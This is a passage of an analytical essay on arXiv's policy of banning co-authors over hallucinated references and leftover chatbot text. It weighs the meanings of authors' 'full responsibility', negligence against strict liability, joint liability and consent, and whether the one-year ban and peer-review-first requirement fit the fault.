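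The nearest thing to evidence comes from arXiv's rejections. Yin and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that moderators had rejected and found hallucinated references at 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. They take this as a sign that hallucinated references tend to occur alongside other problems, and note that arXiv's moderation is not designed to check reference lists systematically. They are probably right, but moderators may have rejected some papers because they happened to notice a hallucinated reference. Inexperienced authors, who produce more hallucinated references, may also have more papers rejected for unrelated reasons. The team estimates that 78.8% of hallucinated references get past moderation.

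The same data suggest that the false references come from many people, not just a few producing junk. On arXiv, the share of papers with at least half their references unmatched rose by only 0.1 percentage points, a small fraction of the rise in the share with a few. Rates were higher in computer science and social science than in other fields, and higher for small teams than for large ones. Senior authors on affected arXiv papers had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers. So in a typical case, a small, fairly inexperienced team has one or two false references among many real ones.

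Yin and colleagues also found that the genuine references in affected papers favoured prominent researchers, as the hallucinated ones did, which suggests that an LLM chose some of the genuine ones too. A reader who finds one false reference therefore has some reason to doubt that the authors read the others, but that is far from enough reason to doubt the paper's measurements.

Chris Graf, who directs research integrity at Springer Nature, told Naddaf and Quill that hallucinated references more often reflect broader problems with the content. In some cases, however, Springer Nature corrected the paper after authors documented how the error arose, for example through a translation tool, and showed that the rest was reliable. Graf gave no numbers, and he sees only papers that somebody thought worth investigating. His account still supports a weaker version of Dietterich's inference, that a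 false reference is a good reason to stop assuming that the authors were careful until they show that the rest of the paper is reliable.

Citing real work that journals have retracted is a related fault. It is a warning sign about a paper, but most papers that do it are not later retracted. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) reports that biomedical papers citing retracted work had about three times the odds of later retraction, compared with papers from the same journal and year with reference lists of similar length. Among papers other than review articles, journals later retracted 0.036% of those that cited no retracted work and 0.35% of those that cited one. Even among papers that cited five or more, they retracted only 10 out of 441. Retraction is slow and rare, so more than 10 of the 441 may be unsound.

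## What it means for each author to take full responsibility

A hallucinated reference shows that somebody on the team failed to check it. Under arXiv's responsibility clause, every author is fully responsible for the error, including those who didn't work on the bibliography. Coelho, who blogs as luispedro, thought the two sides of the dispute were arguing about different things. Much of the confusion comes from the phrase "full responsibility", which can mean at least three things.

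### Answering, checking and liability

In a hypothetical paper with 12 authors and 60 references, one author had a chatbot compile the bibliography, which cites a work that does not exist. Another author, a statistician, analysed the data and left the references to her colleague. In what sense is she responsible for the false reference?

She may have to answer for the fault. If a reader writes to her about it, she has to find out what happened and get the paper corrected, and can't just reply that references were somebody else's job. Or she may have had a duty to check, in which case she should have looked up all 60 works herself before the team submitted the paper. Or she may be liable, meaning that arXiv can penalise her for the fault whatever she did or failed to do.

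An author could have to answer to readers for an error without having had a duty to check for it, much as a newspaper editor answers for a reporter's mistake. She could also be liable without having neglected any duty. arXiv has never specified whether "full responsibility" means answering for errors, checking for them, or being liable for them. Dietterich announced the penalty as a clarification, as if liability had always been part of the clause. Coelho accused arXiv of making a sweeping change while claiming to be "just clarifying".

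None of the named critics objected to being held accountable for a paper. Miller objected to a duty to check all of it. Kontorovich worried about liability, and asked whether arXiv would ban him over a paper uploaded without his knowledge. Gehlbach defended a duty to check, but his defense doesn't resolve Kontorovich's worry.

### Negligence and strict liability

Lawyers distinguish two grounds for making someone pay for a bad outcome. One is negligence, the fault of not taking the care one owed. The other is strict liability, under which a person pays whether or not they were at fault. In many countries, for example, a manufacturer has to compensate someone injured by a defective product even if the factory took every reasonable precaution.

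Dietterich's wording sounds like a negligence standard, because he would penalise authors for a failing (they "did not check"). That standard fits the author who pasted in the chatbot's bibliography. Whether it fits the statistician depends on how much care she owed. She was negligent too if every author must verify every reference. But if she was entitled to leave the bibliography to a colleague she had no reason to doubt, she did nothing wrong, and banning her would impose strict liability. So people who disagree about an author's duties will also disagree about whether arXiv's rule punishes negligence or imposes strict liability.

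In practice, the rule does not require every author to check every reference. If all 60 works had existed, nobody would have asked whether the statistician looked them up, so she can either check the references or accept the risk that nobody else did.

Sigurðsson said in July that co-authors are jointly responsible only if they agreed to be listed. This protects people whose names were added in secret, but the rule still covers co-authors who were not negligent. The statistician agreed to be listed and so is still responsible, even though agreeing to be an author is not negligent.

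Miller gave Grove an example that shows the difference between negligence and strict liability. Since a stroke left him with less use of his dominant hand, he said, he can see how an author might try to delete a flawed citation without the keyboard registering it. Under a negligence rule, arXiv would have to ask whether the author should have checked the file again, but under strict liability the author would be responsible either way.

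The ethicists Helgesson and Eriksson (2017), in *Responsibility for scientific misconduct in collaborative papers*, distinguish being responsible from being held responsible. Whether someone is to blame is a moral question, they argue, but a community can decide by convention whom to hold responsible, as with strict liability. They would hold co-authors responsible for misconduct only if they took part in it, encouraged it, or knew about or suspected it and did nothing. They argue that blame for wrongdoing requires intention or recklessness in other areas of life, and that the same standard should apply to research.

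They were writing about fraud, so their argument only partly applies to AI errors. Recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is harder to establish than negligence. A colleague's invented data can also be almost impossible for others to detect, while anyone with a search engine can usually spot an invented reference. It is therefore more reasonable to expect co-authors to notice an invented reference, though this doesn't show that every co-author has to check for them.

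### Miller's question about citations

Miller's question on X was about a duty to check citations in a language that only a co-author can read and technical material that only a co-author understands. Wilkins quoted it as an example of academics in shock.

An author can confirm that a cited work exists without knowing its language or its field. Someone who knows no Japanese can paste a Japanese title into a search engine or look for the article on the journal's contents page. Someone who has never studied quantum chemistry can confirm that a quantum chemistry paper appeared in the volume cited. But to judge whether the work supports the claim, the author has to read and understand it. Miller is right that no ordinary amount of care will enable an author to do that far outside their own field.

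But arXiv's ban does not cover citing a real work that fails to support a claim. Miller's objection is therefore a good argument against requiring authors to verify everything in a paper, but a weak one against banning them for citing works that do not exist.

It has some force even there because, as *Nature*'s journalists found, articles in regional journals can be hard to trace. An author who can't find one can ask for a copy from the colleague who supplied the reference. If the colleague can't produce one, the author has a new reason for doubt. And if a determined search doesn't settle whether the article exists, arXiv could hardly call the evidence incontrovertible.

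### Gehlbach's standard

Gehlbach holds his co-authors' work to a much more demanding standard. If a colleague drafted a section, he reads every sentence until he understands and agrees with it, which can take days. If a graduate student wrote the code, he runs it. If a junior colleague wrote a proof, he works through it and asks questions. He also reads the papers that a co-author cited in the introduction. He argues that arXiv's policy changes nothing for researchers who already work like this, since an LLM is one more co-author whose work needs checking, and that anyone who finds the policy unreasonable should ask hard questions about their own earlier papers.

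He has a point about the earlier papers. A researcher who never looked at a co-author's bibliography in 2015 was also trusting someone else to be careful, and readers had no way of knowing. But if many good researchers asked themselves those questions and found that they had verified only their own parts of papers that turned out to be sound, they could reasonably conclude that division of labour works and that Gehlbach's standard is stricter than good research needs. A political scientist writing with one or two colleagues in the same field may be able to meet it, but a geneticist working with clinicians and statisticians probably can't.

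Gehlbach's comparison between an LLM and a human co-author also leaves out the reasons a researcher can have for trusting a colleague. The researcher may know that the colleague has been careful for ten years and can ask how the colleague arrived at a reference, and the colleague has a reputation to lose. An author who pastes in an LLM's references has none of these grounds for trusting them. So a researcher can, without contradiction, leave some of a trusted colleague's work unchecked and still insist that someone check everything an LLM produces.

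### Trusting expertise one lacks

The best-known defence of relying on colleagues long predates chatbots. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argues that someone can rationally believe a claim without having the evidence for it, or even being able to understand that evidence, if they have good reason to think that an expert has carried out the necessary inquiry. Otherwise, he argues, most of what people believe in any complex society would be irrational, because there is more relevant evidence than anyone could master. He adds that someone who insisted on checking everything personally would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

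He applied this to scientists, using the example of a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. The physicists then split into five groups to analyse more than two million pictures, and found 47 of the events they were looking for. One group spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of the data. Hardwig wrote that many of the 99 would not know how a given number in the paper was reached. By Gehlbach's standard they should not have signed it, and probably none of the others should have either.

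Hardwig's defence of trust applies only if a chain of people relying on one another ends with somebody who has the evidence. In the physics paper, somebody made each measurement. In the invented paper, the statistician relied on her colleague, the colleague relied on a chatbot, and nobody looked for the missing work. Hardwig's argument can excuse the statistician if she had good reason to think her colleague had looked, but not the colleague, who had no good reason to think the chatbot had.

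How good the statistician's reasons were depends on what she knew. A colleague's long record of careful bibliographies would once have been enough reason to trust a new one. But if she knew the colleague now drafts with an LLM, she had grounds to ask whether anyone had looked up the references. Asking takes a minute and requires no expertise in the colleague's field.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, bars AI systems from authorship because they cannot take responsibility for a paper. arXiv gave the same reason in 2023 when it wrote the responsibility clause. Neil Levy, a philosopher at Macquarie University and Oxford, replies in *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2024) that many human authors can't take responsibility for their papers either. Co-authors may understand the data analysis and little else, and in some large medical studies nobody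 can vouch for the whole paper.

Levy sees three options for journals. They could drop responsibility as a condition of authorship, but might then have to accept AI systems as authors. They could enforce it strictly and demote many researchers to a kind of "authorship-lite". Or they could ask each author to answer only for their own contribution, which he considers the smallest change from current practice. According to the Ethics Blog, Gert Helgesson and William Bülow replied that this was already the right reading of the existing rules, provided that authors also act on any suspicions they have about other parts of the paper.

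If Levy's last option works, arXiv could have kept chatbots off the author list without making every human author responsible for the whole paper, because a chatbot cannot take responsibility for even one paragraph it wrote.

There is still a case for holding every author responsible for the whole paper. In *What's the Point of Authors?*, Habgood-Coote compares four arrangements: holding every author accountable for every claim, holding one author accountable for everything, holding each accountable for their own part, or holding the group accountable collectively. The first gives all the authors an incentive to double-check the whole paper, which should improve quality but takes a great deal of labour. Habgood-Coote would rather replace the single role of author with several, including a guarantor who vouches for the whole paper and contributors who answer for their own parts. The essay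 itself uses this system, with about 40 contributors and one guarantor.

Helgesson and Eriksson doubt that a guarantor could do this in a big collaboration. Teams form because no one person has all the necessary expertise, and a leader who checked everyone's work in detail would slow research considerably. This is a serious problem for checking data and proofs, but much less so for references. A 2015 paper from CERN, the European physics laboratory, listed 5,154 authors, yet one person could have confirmed that every work it cited existed.

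### What medical journals and scientific societies ask

Medical journals have faced the same ambiguity for years. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes what Helgesson and Eriksson call the most influential authorship guidelines. Its *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* requires every author to do four things: contribute substantially to the research, draft the paper or review it critically, approve the final version, and accept accountability.

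ICMJE's accountability condition requires "Agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work" in making sure that any doubts about the paper's accuracy or integrity are "appropriately investigated and resolved". Authors therefore seem to be promising to help sort out problems, which is responsibility in the sense of answering. Without the part about investigating doubts, the condition would seem to match arXiv's rule.

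Even specialists disagree about what ICMJE's condition means. Segerdahl (2018), who edits a research ethics blog, admitted that he could not put it into his own words until he read an article by Helgesson and Eriksson, which identified three possible meanings. The condition could make all authors responsible for fraud anywhere in the paper, even if they knew nothing about it. It could require them to help with an investigation once somebody raises a suspicion. Or it could require them both to help and to start an investigation themselves if they become suspicious while the research is still under way. Helgesson and Eriksson preferred the third meaning and asked ICMJE to make it explicit. Habgood-Coote, however, takes ICMJE to hold every author accountable for every claim.

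ICMJE's explanation supports the milder reading. When it added the condition, ICMJE (2013) said that some authors had responded to inquiries about misconduct with "ask someone else". It wanted every author to treat a problem with the paper as their own. But it accepted that most authors cannot take part in every aspect of the research. Its example is a clinician who helped design a study and cared for the patients. The clinician should have full confidence in the co-authors who did the statistics and must make sure that any questions about the analysis are resolved, but ICMJE does not ask the clinician to redo it.

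The main professional societies in arXiv's two biggest fields also allow for some co-authors to bear more responsibility than others. The ACM, the largest society for computing researchers, requires authors to accept responsibility for a work's correctness and integrity, but adds that "not all authors will necessarily be held equally accountable". The American Physical Society adopted its *Supplementary Guidelines on Responsibilities of Coauthors and Collaborators* (2002) after an investigation at Bell Labs into possible misconduct by the physicist Hendrik Schön. Under these guidelines, all co-authors share some responsibility for a paper, but only some of them are responsible for all of it.

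The 2017 European code of conduct for research, which Helgesson and Eriksson quote, contains the closest match to arXiv's clause. It makes all authors fully responsible for a publication's content "unless otherwise specified", so a team can divide the responsibility by stating who did what. arXiv's clause has no such exception.

Recent proposals move further from arXiv's position. ORBIT's *Addressing Accountability and Transparency in Scientific Authorship* summarises a March 2026 article by a group including the editors-in-chief of *Nature* and *JAMA*. The group accepts that in large multidisciplinary teams, not every author can be accountable for everything. It wants all authors to be accountable for their own contributions, and some to take charge of the accuracy and integrity of the whole paper. Its review of nearly 150 leading US research universities found that only 42% explicitly tied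 authorship credit to accountability in their guidelines, so a researcher could easily have signed papers without ever being told what responsibility that carried.

### How much checking is reasonable

If confirming that a work exists takes about two minutes, one author of the hypothetical paper with 12 authors and 60 references can check the whole list in about two hours. If all 12 check the whole list, it takes about 24 hours of work in total. They could instead check five references each, which would take about ten minutes per person and two hours in total, and the author who reads Japanese could take the Japanese references.

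The extra 22 hours would catch few additional false references. Suppose one careful check catches nine false references in ten. A second, independent check would catch nine in ten of the rest, bringing the total to 99 in 100 for another two hours of work. The other ten authors would then spend 20 hours looking for the remaining one in 100. The checks would also not be fully independent, since a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent paper could fool all 12 authors. Authors who know that 11 others are checking the same list may also be less careful.

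Gehlbach's standard would take far more time. If reading each of the 60 cited papers took an hour, each of the 12 authors would need 60 hours, or 720 in total. Some of that reading would improve the paper, and the authors who wrote the argument should have done much of it already. But readers would seem to gain little if the statistician also read all 60.

Miller's complaint about authors whose time is worth thousands of dollars an hour is reasonable if arXiv expects 24 hours of duplicated checking. But it doesn't justify skipping the two hours of checking. A team that spent months on a study has time for that, and needn't assign it to its most expensive member.

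A reasonable duty, then, starts with one competent check of every reference by someone the team has agreed on. That person should check the final file, because an LLM can add a false reference while reformatting a correct list, as happened to Hullman's friend. Anyone who uses an LLM should also check its output before passing it on. ICMJE similarly tells authors to review AI output carefully because it can sound authoritative but be wrong.

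The other authors have lighter duties, but they should still read the final version, know who checked the references, and speak up if anything looks odd. Palermos (2022), in *Responsibility in epistemic collaborations*, argues that individual members of a team may be responsible for breaking joint commitments on which its coordination depends. An author who promised to check the references and didn't would be a clear case, and one who approved the final version without opening it would be a less clear one.

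By this standard, the same co-author can be negligent about one fault and blameless about another, though arXiv's penalty is the same for both. If a chatbot's offer to revise the summary is left in the main text, every author who approved that version failed to read it carefully. But the statistician could have read every page carefully and had no reason to suspect a plausible reference to a nonexistent paper.

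neuralreckoning's master's student, whom senior colleagues never showed the final version, has neglected nothing in either case. Coelho wrote that responsibility should go to those with the power to change things, and here the senior authors had that power. ICMJE would fault them for a different reason, because they denied a co-author the chance to approve the paper.

When authors share a duty to check a paper, each can claim to have thought somebody else was doing it, and an outsider usually can't tell whether that is true. A similar excuse led ICMJE to tighten its rules in 2013. A team can deal with this problem by recording, before submission, who checked the references, and by naming that person in the paper.

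## Whether co-authors who did not cause the error should be banned

A team that records who checked its references can later identify who was careless, but under arXiv's rule the record may not protect the other authors. None of Dietterich's five posts said outright that the ban applies to every author. Readers inferred this from the responsibility clause. Later in May, Timmer (2026) reported for Ars Technica that arXiv's leadership had confirmed the policy as official. In July, CERN Courier largely supported the readers' inference, writing that arXiv "typically" holds all co-authors jointly responsible. "Typically" leaves room for exceptions, and the fairness dispute is mostly about how many there should be.

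### The argument from control

The objection is that banning every author is unjust to some of them, because a penalty should fall only on people who could have prevented the fault, and some co-authors could not have. Someone can accept this and still want a severe penalty for whoever pasted in the reference. Coelho, for one, thinks it is wrong to punish authors for what they may not control, even when the thing being punished is also wrong.

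To Kovanovic, banning every author for one person's bad reference seems harsh now that teams are larger. In the article that ScienceAlert republished, he accepts that when researchers worked alone or in twos and threes, it was reasonable to expect each of them to take responsibility for the whole paper. Many papers now have four or five authors and a growing number have hundreds, each working on a specialty and trusting the rest to do the same. But size alone doesn't show that anyone lacked control, since any one of 200 authors could look up the references. It does make it more wasteful for everyone to check them, and it increases the number of blameless people who would be banned for one slip.

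Coelho's version depends more on expertise. Coelho, who has worked in both computer science and the life sciences, thinks scientists often don't realise how differently even neighbouring fields operate. In some fields a paper takes less than a year of one person's work, and its two or three authors all know it intimately. A big life-science paper can take more than ten person-years and have 20 to 30 authors, several of whom never worked on it at the same time. Some of them cannot judge everything in the paper even in principle. He says people collaborate precisely to share expertise as well as work. If he is right that scientists know so little about how other fields operate, that may be why the rule seemed obvious to some researchers and absurd to others.

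He also wants authors with more power to bear more responsibility. He notes that in the life sciences the corresponding author, who deals with the journal and is often senior, gets more of the credit. He lists the papers on which he was first or last author separately on his own CV, because he expects to benefit more from them. Equal blame looks odd in this light, because a middle author who ran one experiment gets a small share of the credit for a successful paper but the same ban as the head of the laboratory for a paper with a hallucinated reference.

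The objection is weak where it claims that some co-authors could not have prevented the error. Co-authors often cannot prevent bad statistics or invented data, but almost anyone can look up a cited title or notice a leftover chatbot remark. The claim does hold for authors who never saw the final file, those whose colleagues changed it after they had approved it, and people who did not know they were listed as authors. For everyone else, the objection has to be that arXiv asks too much of them, which is arguable but much less decisive than a lack of control.

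### What joint liability is supposed to achieve

The main argument for banning every co-author is that the shared risk would encourage them to raise doubts before they post a paper. If only the person who added a reference could be banned, a colleague who doubted it would lose little by keeping quiet to avoid an awkward conversation.

Joint liability also removes a reason to shift blame. If arXiv banned only the person at fault and asked the team to name that person, the senior authors would have a motive to name a student, who depends on them for funding and recommendations and might go along with it. When arXiv bans the whole team, the senior authors are banned no matter whom they name.

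The AI researcher Michael Saxon made the related point that the rule applies to supervisors who put their names on many papers. The head of a large group may co-author a paper every few weeks without adding any references. A rule that punished only the person who added a faulty reference would almost never apply to the group's head, even though they probably have the most power to decide how the group uses LLMs.

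Another argument against exempting co-authors who did not cause the error is that the exemption would cover people who bought their place on the author list. Paper mills are companies that sell these places, and Dietterich told Nature that some of the AI-generated content comes from them. Somebody who buys a place has written nothing, and so has not caused the hallucinated reference.

arXiv is also badly placed to find out who did what. According to 澎湃新闻 (2026), a Chinese news site known in English as The Paper, it has nearly 300 volunteer moderators handling about 1,000 papers a day. They see the submission, not the drafts and emails behind it. Sanders, the Purdue biologist, told Grove that universities can get at documentation that journals don't have, and the same is true of universities and arXiv.

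The main weakness in the defence of joint liability is that co-authors with a reason to check a paper may not be able to. A student, for example, can ask a professor for the final file and not get it. Joint liability also punishes authors who did check every reference, if a colleague's chatbot later adds a fake one. A rule that spared authors who could prove they had checked would encourage checking at least as much, though arXiv would have to judge the proof.

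Some people would accept the unfairness. Achal Agrawal, who founded India Research Watch, lobbied for a rule requiring applicants to a major Indian research funder to declare their retractions. He told Grove that such punishments are necessary to keep misconduct in check "even when sometimes they might be unfair". He was not talking about arXiv, but its defenders could say the same. They would need to show that banning the co-authors too prevents more errors than banning only the culprit, which nobody has shown so far.

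### How much risk a careful author carries

A hypothetical calculation shows why people on large teams were alarmed. Suppose that each author of a paper independently has a 1% chance of adding a hallucinated reference that nobody catches before posting. The chance that none of *n* authors does so is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that the paper contains at least one such reference is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 3% with 3 authors, 18% with 20 and 63% with 100.

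Under the same assumptions, an author who never makes this mistake still has a 17% chance of being on an affected paper if it has 19 other authors. A careful supervisor who co-authors ten papers in a year, each with four other people, has a 33% chance of being on at least one affected paper. The chance of a ban is lower in both cases because arXiv misses most hallucinated references.

Yin and colleagues found that the share of references that are hallucinated is substantially higher in papers by one person or a small team, and drops sharply as teams grow. This doesn't fit the idea that every author adds the same independent risk, which would give papers with 20 authors nearly seven times as many hallucinated references, on average, as papers with three. Large teams may write longer reference lists, so a paper could have a lower share but still contain the single hallucinated reference that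 is enough for a ban. But if 20-author papers did contain nearly seven times as many, their lists would have to be nearly seven times as long just to keep the share constant, and longer still for it to fall.

So the invented assumptions are wrong, probably in more than one way. However many authors a paper has, only one or two people may handle the bibliography, and the others may notice some of their mistakes. If one author compiles the list and has a 3% chance of adding a hallucinated reference, and each co-author has a 10% chance of spotting it, the risk that it stays in the paper is 2.4% with three authors and 0.4% with 20. These numbers are invented too, but the risk now falls as the number of authors rises, as it does in Yin and colleagues' comparison. That comparison doesn't show that co-authors are catching errors, because small teams may also be less experienced or rely more on LLMs.

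This partly supports the rule's defenders. If the pattern continues, the bans should fall most often on people who wrote alone, who have no innocent co-authors, and on small teams, whose members can most easily check each other's work. But it also weakens the defenders' argument about incentives. The arXiv data end in August 2025, nine months before Dietterich's thread, so the rate was already low in large teams without the threat of a one-year ban. Even if bans on large teams are rare, they can still be unfair to the people they affect. When one member of a 20-author team makes an error, 19 others share the penalty, compared with two in a team of three.

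### A name added without consent

Kontorovich's question to Dietterich was partly about how arXiv would tell whether authors had agreed to be listed. In July, Sigurðsson settled the principle that joint responsibility depends on consent, and he called secretly adding an author "a major academic misconduct". He did not explain how arXiv would know who had consented.

arXiv currently relies on the submitter, who uploads the paper and affirms that the other authors have consented. *Authority Records*, an arXiv help page, tells anyone who believes that authorship has been falsified to write to user support with a complete explanation, after which staff may need to contact the submitter. This does not help someone who has never heard of the paper. The obvious safeguard would be for arXiv to write to every listed author before suspending any of them, but Sigurðsson did not say whether it does.

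In CERN Courier's wording, joint responsibility applies only when everyone listed has consented. Taken literally, this means that one name added without consent would release all the real authors too, so a careless team could protect itself by adding a stranger. Sigurðsson presumably meant that arXiv would spare only the stranger.

### An author who denies having agreed

Kontorovich also raised the converse case, in which he and a colleague write an AI-generated paper together, and the colleague submits it and gets banned. The other author then has a good reason to claim that he never consented. Before the penalty, disowning a bad preprint saved an author some embarrassment, but it could now save him a year's access to arXiv.

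Sigurðsson's comments in CERN Courier do not cover false denials. *Authority Records* says that arXiv "will not adjudicate authorship disputes" over submissions. It sends complaints to the submitter's institution, where an officer may report the findings of an investigation to arXiv, which then decides what to do. The institution can read the emails, but Grove describes institutional investigations as slow and often secret. A one-year ban could easily end before the investigation does. arXiv has not said whether the disputed author stays banned in the meantime, or what happens if the submitter has no institution.

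arXiv does hold one useful kind of evidence. The submitter receives a password for each paper, and co-authors can use it to register themselves as owners. Someone who registered months ago can hardly claim not to have known about the paper. Failing to register proves nothing, though, because arXiv only recommends it. A false denial is also risky in a team that has exchanged drafts, since it accuses a colleague of serious misconduct and the colleague can produce the correspondence.

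### A collaboration of thousands

For the largest teams, arXiv has mostly given up joint liability. If a member posts a paper without clearance, arXiv leaves it mainly to the collaboration to deal with that person, though it would also flag them for close inspection. Sigurðsson said that on several occasions a member has posted a manuscript that had not been through the collaboration's internal process, or outsiders have listed a collaboration on a paper it knew nothing about.

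In both of those cases, somebody broke the rules. A harder case is a paper that went through internal review properly but still contained a hallucinated reference. Nobody posted it without clearance, so the collaboration has no such person to identify, and Sigurðsson did not say whom arXiv would penalise in that case.

He also didn't say how large a team has to be. Kovanovic was worried about teams of dozens or hundreds of authors, and Coelho about teams of 20 or 30. A team of either size may have no formal body to investigate its members. The best reason for treating physics collaborations differently is that they can discipline their own members, so arXiv doesn't have to. That reason depends on a team's procedures rather than its size, so a group of 30 that had named someone to check the final file could fairly ask for the same treatment.

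### A student's unchecked section

Suppose a doctoral student has a chatbot draft her paper's review of earlier work, and her supervisor and two colleagues sign off without looking at it. The case for joint liability is strongest here, because the supervisor can ask how she wrote the section, has some duty to train her, and will take credit for the paper. If arXiv banned only the student, the person with the most power to prevent the error would go unpunished.

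This argument is least convincing when the roles are reversed, as in neuralreckoning's example of a master's student whose seniors never show the student the final version. Sigurðsson did not mention students. Sholto David, who investigates research fraud, told Grove he worried that tougher sanctions could catch people out unfairly, especially students. He would prefer institutions to investigate and sanction individuals, as other employers do. But he admitted that the current situation is inadequate, and he thought arXiv's policy seemed reasonable at first glance.

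The student's best argument may come from arXiv's own *Authority Records* page, which makes submitters responsible for ensuring that all co-authors have consented "to submission of the work", not just to being authors. Someone who joined a project in March but never saw the file that went to arXiv in June could say that nobody asked for that consent. Sigurðsson has not said which kind of consent he meant. If he meant consent to the submission, arXiv could spare this student without changing its policy.

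### A junior author who depends on arXiv

Coelho asked about a junior author whose own contribution gets flagged, and feared that this person would never again be a normal co-author on an arXiv preprint. Sigurðsson describes milder consequences, since the requirement to pass peer review before posting follows only some suspensions and usually ends after three papers. But the same ban does more harm to a researcher on a two-year contract, who may have to apply for the next post with no recent preprints to show, than to a professor with a permanent job, who can wait a year.

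The damage could also extend to later collaborations. Sigurðsson's answers don't make clear whether a colleague who isn't suspended may post a paper that lists a suspended author. If that isn't allowed, every later team working with a suspended author would have to either delay its paper or leave that person out, which is much easier to do to a junior researcher than to a senior one.

He did say that the requirement for peer review depends on the reason for the suspension. arXiv could use this to treat co-authors differently, for instance by imposing the requirement on whoever pasted in the reference but not on a colleague who trusted that person, though he did not say it would. Dietterich told *Nature* that moderators will consider appeals, but did not say whether an author can win one by showing that someone else made the mistake.

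### Other ways of assigning the penalty

Banning only the submitter would be simple, because arXiv always knows who that is. It already takes this approach in its October limit of two new papers a month, which counts only the papers a person submits themselves, as theHigherGeometer (2026) noted on Mastodon. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that large collaborations could get round the limit by having different members submit. Victor Galitski of the University of Maryland gave the same warning, according to 澎湃新闻.

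Banning only the submitter would have the same weakness, since the team could have someone else submit its papers. It would also give supervisors a reason to have students upload the papers. And some submitters are not authors, because arXiv lets approved conference organisers and journals submit papers on authors' behalf.

Under Habgood-Coote's proposal, a named guarantor would vouch for the whole paper, and so would at least have accepted the risk of a ban knowingly. But teams might give the role to whoever was least able to refuse. Existing journal rules also do not necessarily excuse the other authors. ARCC Journals, for example, requires the corresponding author to ensure that everyone approves the final version, but adds that this administrative role does not reduce the others' responsibility.

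Contribution statements, in which a team lists who did what, come closer to Coelho's idea that responsibility should follow control. To be useful, they would have to be more specific than usual, because crediting three people with "writing" does not identify who compiled the bibliography. They could also be abused, because a team writes its own statement. Senior authors could name a student as responsible for the references before any error was found, and a moderator could not tell whether the statement was true.

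Requiring co-authors to confirm their authorship before a paper is posted would help more with the hard cases. Herrera asked for this in his reply to Dietterich. BestHub reported a fuller version, in which arXiv would list an author only after they had accepted an invitation and had a chance to review the manuscript. This would prevent most false listings and make later denials hard to believe. arXiv's ownership passwords already provide part of this system, but co-authors use them after submission and only if they choose to.

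Requiring every co-author to confirm a submission would add work and delay. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 40,363 submissions in September, with almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. If the average paper had four authors, a number assumed here for illustration, arXiv would need about 120,000 confirmations a month from people other than the submitter. Software could collect nearly all of them, but one colleague on leave could hold up a paper, and a collaboration of thousands would need to confirm as a group. A dishonest submitter could also invent email addresses and confirm on everyone's behalf, unless arXiv tied each confirmation to an established account.

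An author could confirm a paper without opening the file, but would still have had the chance to read it. According to the argument from control, some co-authors lack that chance. The confirmation would have to apply to the exact file that arXiv posts, so that nobody could reformat the references afterwards without asking the authors to confirm again. neuralreckoning's senior authors would then have to send the student the final version before arXiv would post it.

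## Whether the penalty fits the fault

Critics such as Ambrogioni would call the penalty too severe even if arXiv banned only the author who pasted in the made-up reference. The penalty is a one-year ban, which can be followed by a requirement for prior peer review. The requirement may harm a researcher more than the ban does, and arXiv described the requirement quite differently in July than in May.

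### What each part costs

A banned author loses early readers. Suppose a machine learning researcher finishes a paper two months into a ban and submits it to a conference, which accepts it four months later. Colleagues who would normally see the paper on arXiv within days must wait at least ten months for it to appear there. If a rival posts a similar result in the meantime, the rival will seem to have found it first. A one-year ban would do much less harm in a field where people mostly read journals.

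Authors under the peer-review-first requirement can still post to arXiv, but they lose the main reason for doing so, which is to let people read a paper before peer review is finished. The delay varies by field. The leading AI conferences decide within months but reject most submissions, so a good paper may need several attempts. A mathematics journal can take a year or more to decide on a paper.

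arXiv already applied a milder form of the requirement to surveys and position papers in computer science, as Singh (2025) described in an essay for the research institute Data & Society. Under that rule, computer scientists could still post their original research straight away, which authors returning from a ban can't do.

### Whether it was a ban for life

Wilkins read Ambrogioni as claiming that one offence would amount to a lifetime ban from publishing. arXiv cannot impose such a ban, and it never proposed to refuse an author's papers forever. Under Dietterich's wording, though, an author might never again be able to post a paper on arXiv before peer review. Joy Buchanan worried on Economist Writing Every Day (2026) that someone like her might let an error slip through and then be unable to post working papers for the rest of her life.

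In May, the objectors had little reason to think the requirement would end. Dietterich said it applied to "subsequent arXiv submissions" and gave no number or end date. A day later, Ars Technica (2026) called it permanent. *Nature*, which had interviewed Dietterich, reported that returning authors could not post any manuscript without prior acceptance, and did not mention an end to this. In the post about the "flap" that Buchanan reproduced, Sigurðsson explained why arXiv had added consequences but not how long they would last. The blog 4gravitons did call the requirement a kind of probation, but gave no source.

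In July, Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that suspended authors can request reinstatement after the ban, and that the peer-review-first requirement, where it applies, typically ends after three papers. So the penalty is not normally a lifetime ban, even in the limited sense that worried Buchanan. Sigurðsson didn't say whether arXiv had softened the rule after the complaints or whether Dietterich had left out these details.

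The word "typically" allows for exceptions, and if authors have to ask to come back, the ban could last longer than a year for someone who doesn't know to ask. arXiv's moderation policy still doesn't mention the penalty, so a banned author would have to rely on remarks in a physics magazine.

Counting papers instead of months also affects people very unequally. A prolific author could have three papers accepted during the ban. If arXiv counts them, the author could post all three within two calendar months of returning, even under the October limit of two a month. A researcher who finishes one paper a year would need about three years to produce three. The requirement therefore lasts longest for people who write slowly, who are not the ones flooding arXiv.

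### One careless paste

Ambrogioni's argument about copying mistakes in the supplement of a long paper applies even if the penalty is temporary. If one such mistake counts as proof that an author is unreliable, the rule will eventually penalize a reliable author.

Suppose, for illustration, that a careful researcher writes 100 papers in a career, each with a 0.5% chance of containing a fault that the rule covers. The chance of at least one faulty paper is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. If arXiv caught every fault, it would ban about two in five such researchers at some point, although on average only one in 200 of their papers would contain such a fault.

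Careful people have more control over this risk than over ordinary typing errors, because a chatbot's remark can get into a paper only if somebody lets chatbot text in. The author of 4gravitons commented that the rule didn't sound like something people could trigger accidentally unless they were copying directly from an LLM. Minas Karamanis replied that a significant fraction of the people he knows already write their papers with Claude Code, an AI agent, without copying and pasting. He expects this to become more common. People who work that way are always exposed to the risk, but they can reduce it by reading the finished file, including the supplement.

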